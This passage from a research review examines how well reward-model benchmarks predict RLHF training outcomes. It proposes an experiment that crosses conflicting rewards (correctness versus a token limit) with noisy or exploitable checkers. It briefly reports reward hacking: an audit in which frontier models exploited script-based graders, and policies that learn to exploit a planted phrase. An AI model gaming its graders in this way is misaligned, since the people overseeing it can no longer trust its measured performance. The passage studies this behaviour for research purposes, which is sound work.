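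Other studies also find weak links between benchmark scores and results after training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench correlated with worse results after training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) predicted the ranking of PPO-trained policies better than two rival tests of personal preferences, but its rank correlation was only 0.37.

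Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) give one reason for this in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. Ordinary accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, although many don't affect training. Suppose the policy's typical response scores 2, and the reward model gives a good response 0.5 and a bad one 1. The ranking is wrong, but both scores are below average, so training usually makes both responses less likely. Shang and colleagues trained four small policies with 13 reward models, ran each combination three times and used a separate reward model for the reference score. The rank correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

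Their harm-aware accuracy therefore counts a case as correct if

highest score of a rejected response < the larger of the preferred response's score and the policy's average score

This measure usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations were still weak. It is easy to compute because it needs only some sample responses from the policy.

A small comparison in *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) points the same way. Among the three reward models used to train a policy, ArmoRM had the highest RewardBench 2 score and produced the lowest score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation:

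| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | MT-Bench after training |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 66.5 | 71.5 |
| DRM-Multi | 65.6 | 74.8 |
| FsfairX | 62.9 | 73.6 |

Three models are too few to establish a pattern. The evidence as a whole still supports using these benchmarks to rule out poor reward models, but not to choose between good ones.

### What nobody has tested well

Most published comparisons use policies with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and two or three rewards. The exceptions usually increase only the model size or the number of rewards. Zhu and Kang trained models with up to 685 billion parameters, but to study wrong labels, not conflicting objectives. The CorrGRPO experiments used seven rewards, but no policy larger than 7 billion parameters. Larger policies could take more shortcuts or fewer, because a stronger policy may need them less but is also better able to find them.

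Agents that use tools over many steps are another gap. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 13 frontier models exploited script-based graders in 0% to 22.3% of cases, but they found no study that trained agents and measured how such errors affect learning.

Few experiments vary both the conflict between rewards and the noise in them. Li, Woo and colleagues paired correctness with a reward for negative answers. This introduced a conflict and a flaw at the same time, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Ichihara and colleagues gave three rewards different amounts of noise, but all three measured the same underlying value. CHERRL planted a bias in a judge that gave a single overall score.

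### A test of conflict and noise together

The sums of decimals that Egashira and colleagues used would suit such a test. One reward would be for correctness and the other for staying within a token limit. Researchers could then vary two things separately:

- **Conflict:** a generous limit that nearly all of the untrained model's correct solutions meet, or a tight one that half of them exceed.
- **Errors in the correctness reward:** none, random acceptance of 20% of wrong answers, or acceptance of any answer containing a phrase that initially appears in 20% of wrong answers.

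Both faulty checkers start with a J of 0.8, so a later difference between them would mostly reflect what the policy learned to exploit. The phrase should also be about as common in right answers as in wrong ones, because its correlation with success affects training.

Six methods would cover the main approaches: GRPO with fixed weights, GRPO with fixed weights and a backward correction, GDPO, SAW, a constraint on length, and a length reward conditioned on correctness. Each should get the same number of tuning runs. An exact checker would record true accuracy throughout, but nobody would use its results to tune a method or choose a checkpoint.

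The main question is whether errors do more harm when objectives conflict. If random errors lower accuracy by 2 points under the generous limit and 6 under the tight one, conflict adds 4 points to the loss. Estimating this extra loss takes four averages instead of two, so it needs twice as many runs per setting as an ordinary comparison for the same precision. With a standard deviation of 1 point, eight runs in each of the 36 settings (288 in total) would reliably detect an extra loss of 2 points.

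To test the claim that random errors act like a lower weight, researchers could add a control that uses an exact checker but multiplies the correctness weight by 0.8. If GRPO with fixed weights ends at the same balance of accuracy and length as it does with random errors, the lower weight explains most of the damage. If it ends up more accurate, the extra variation in the rewards matters too.

Evaluations also need to account for starting success rates. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints at once, each worth half a point. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the policy sometimes learned only that one, even though the rewards contained no random errors. Without a noise-free run at each limit for comparison, a researcher could easily blame noise for this kind of failure.
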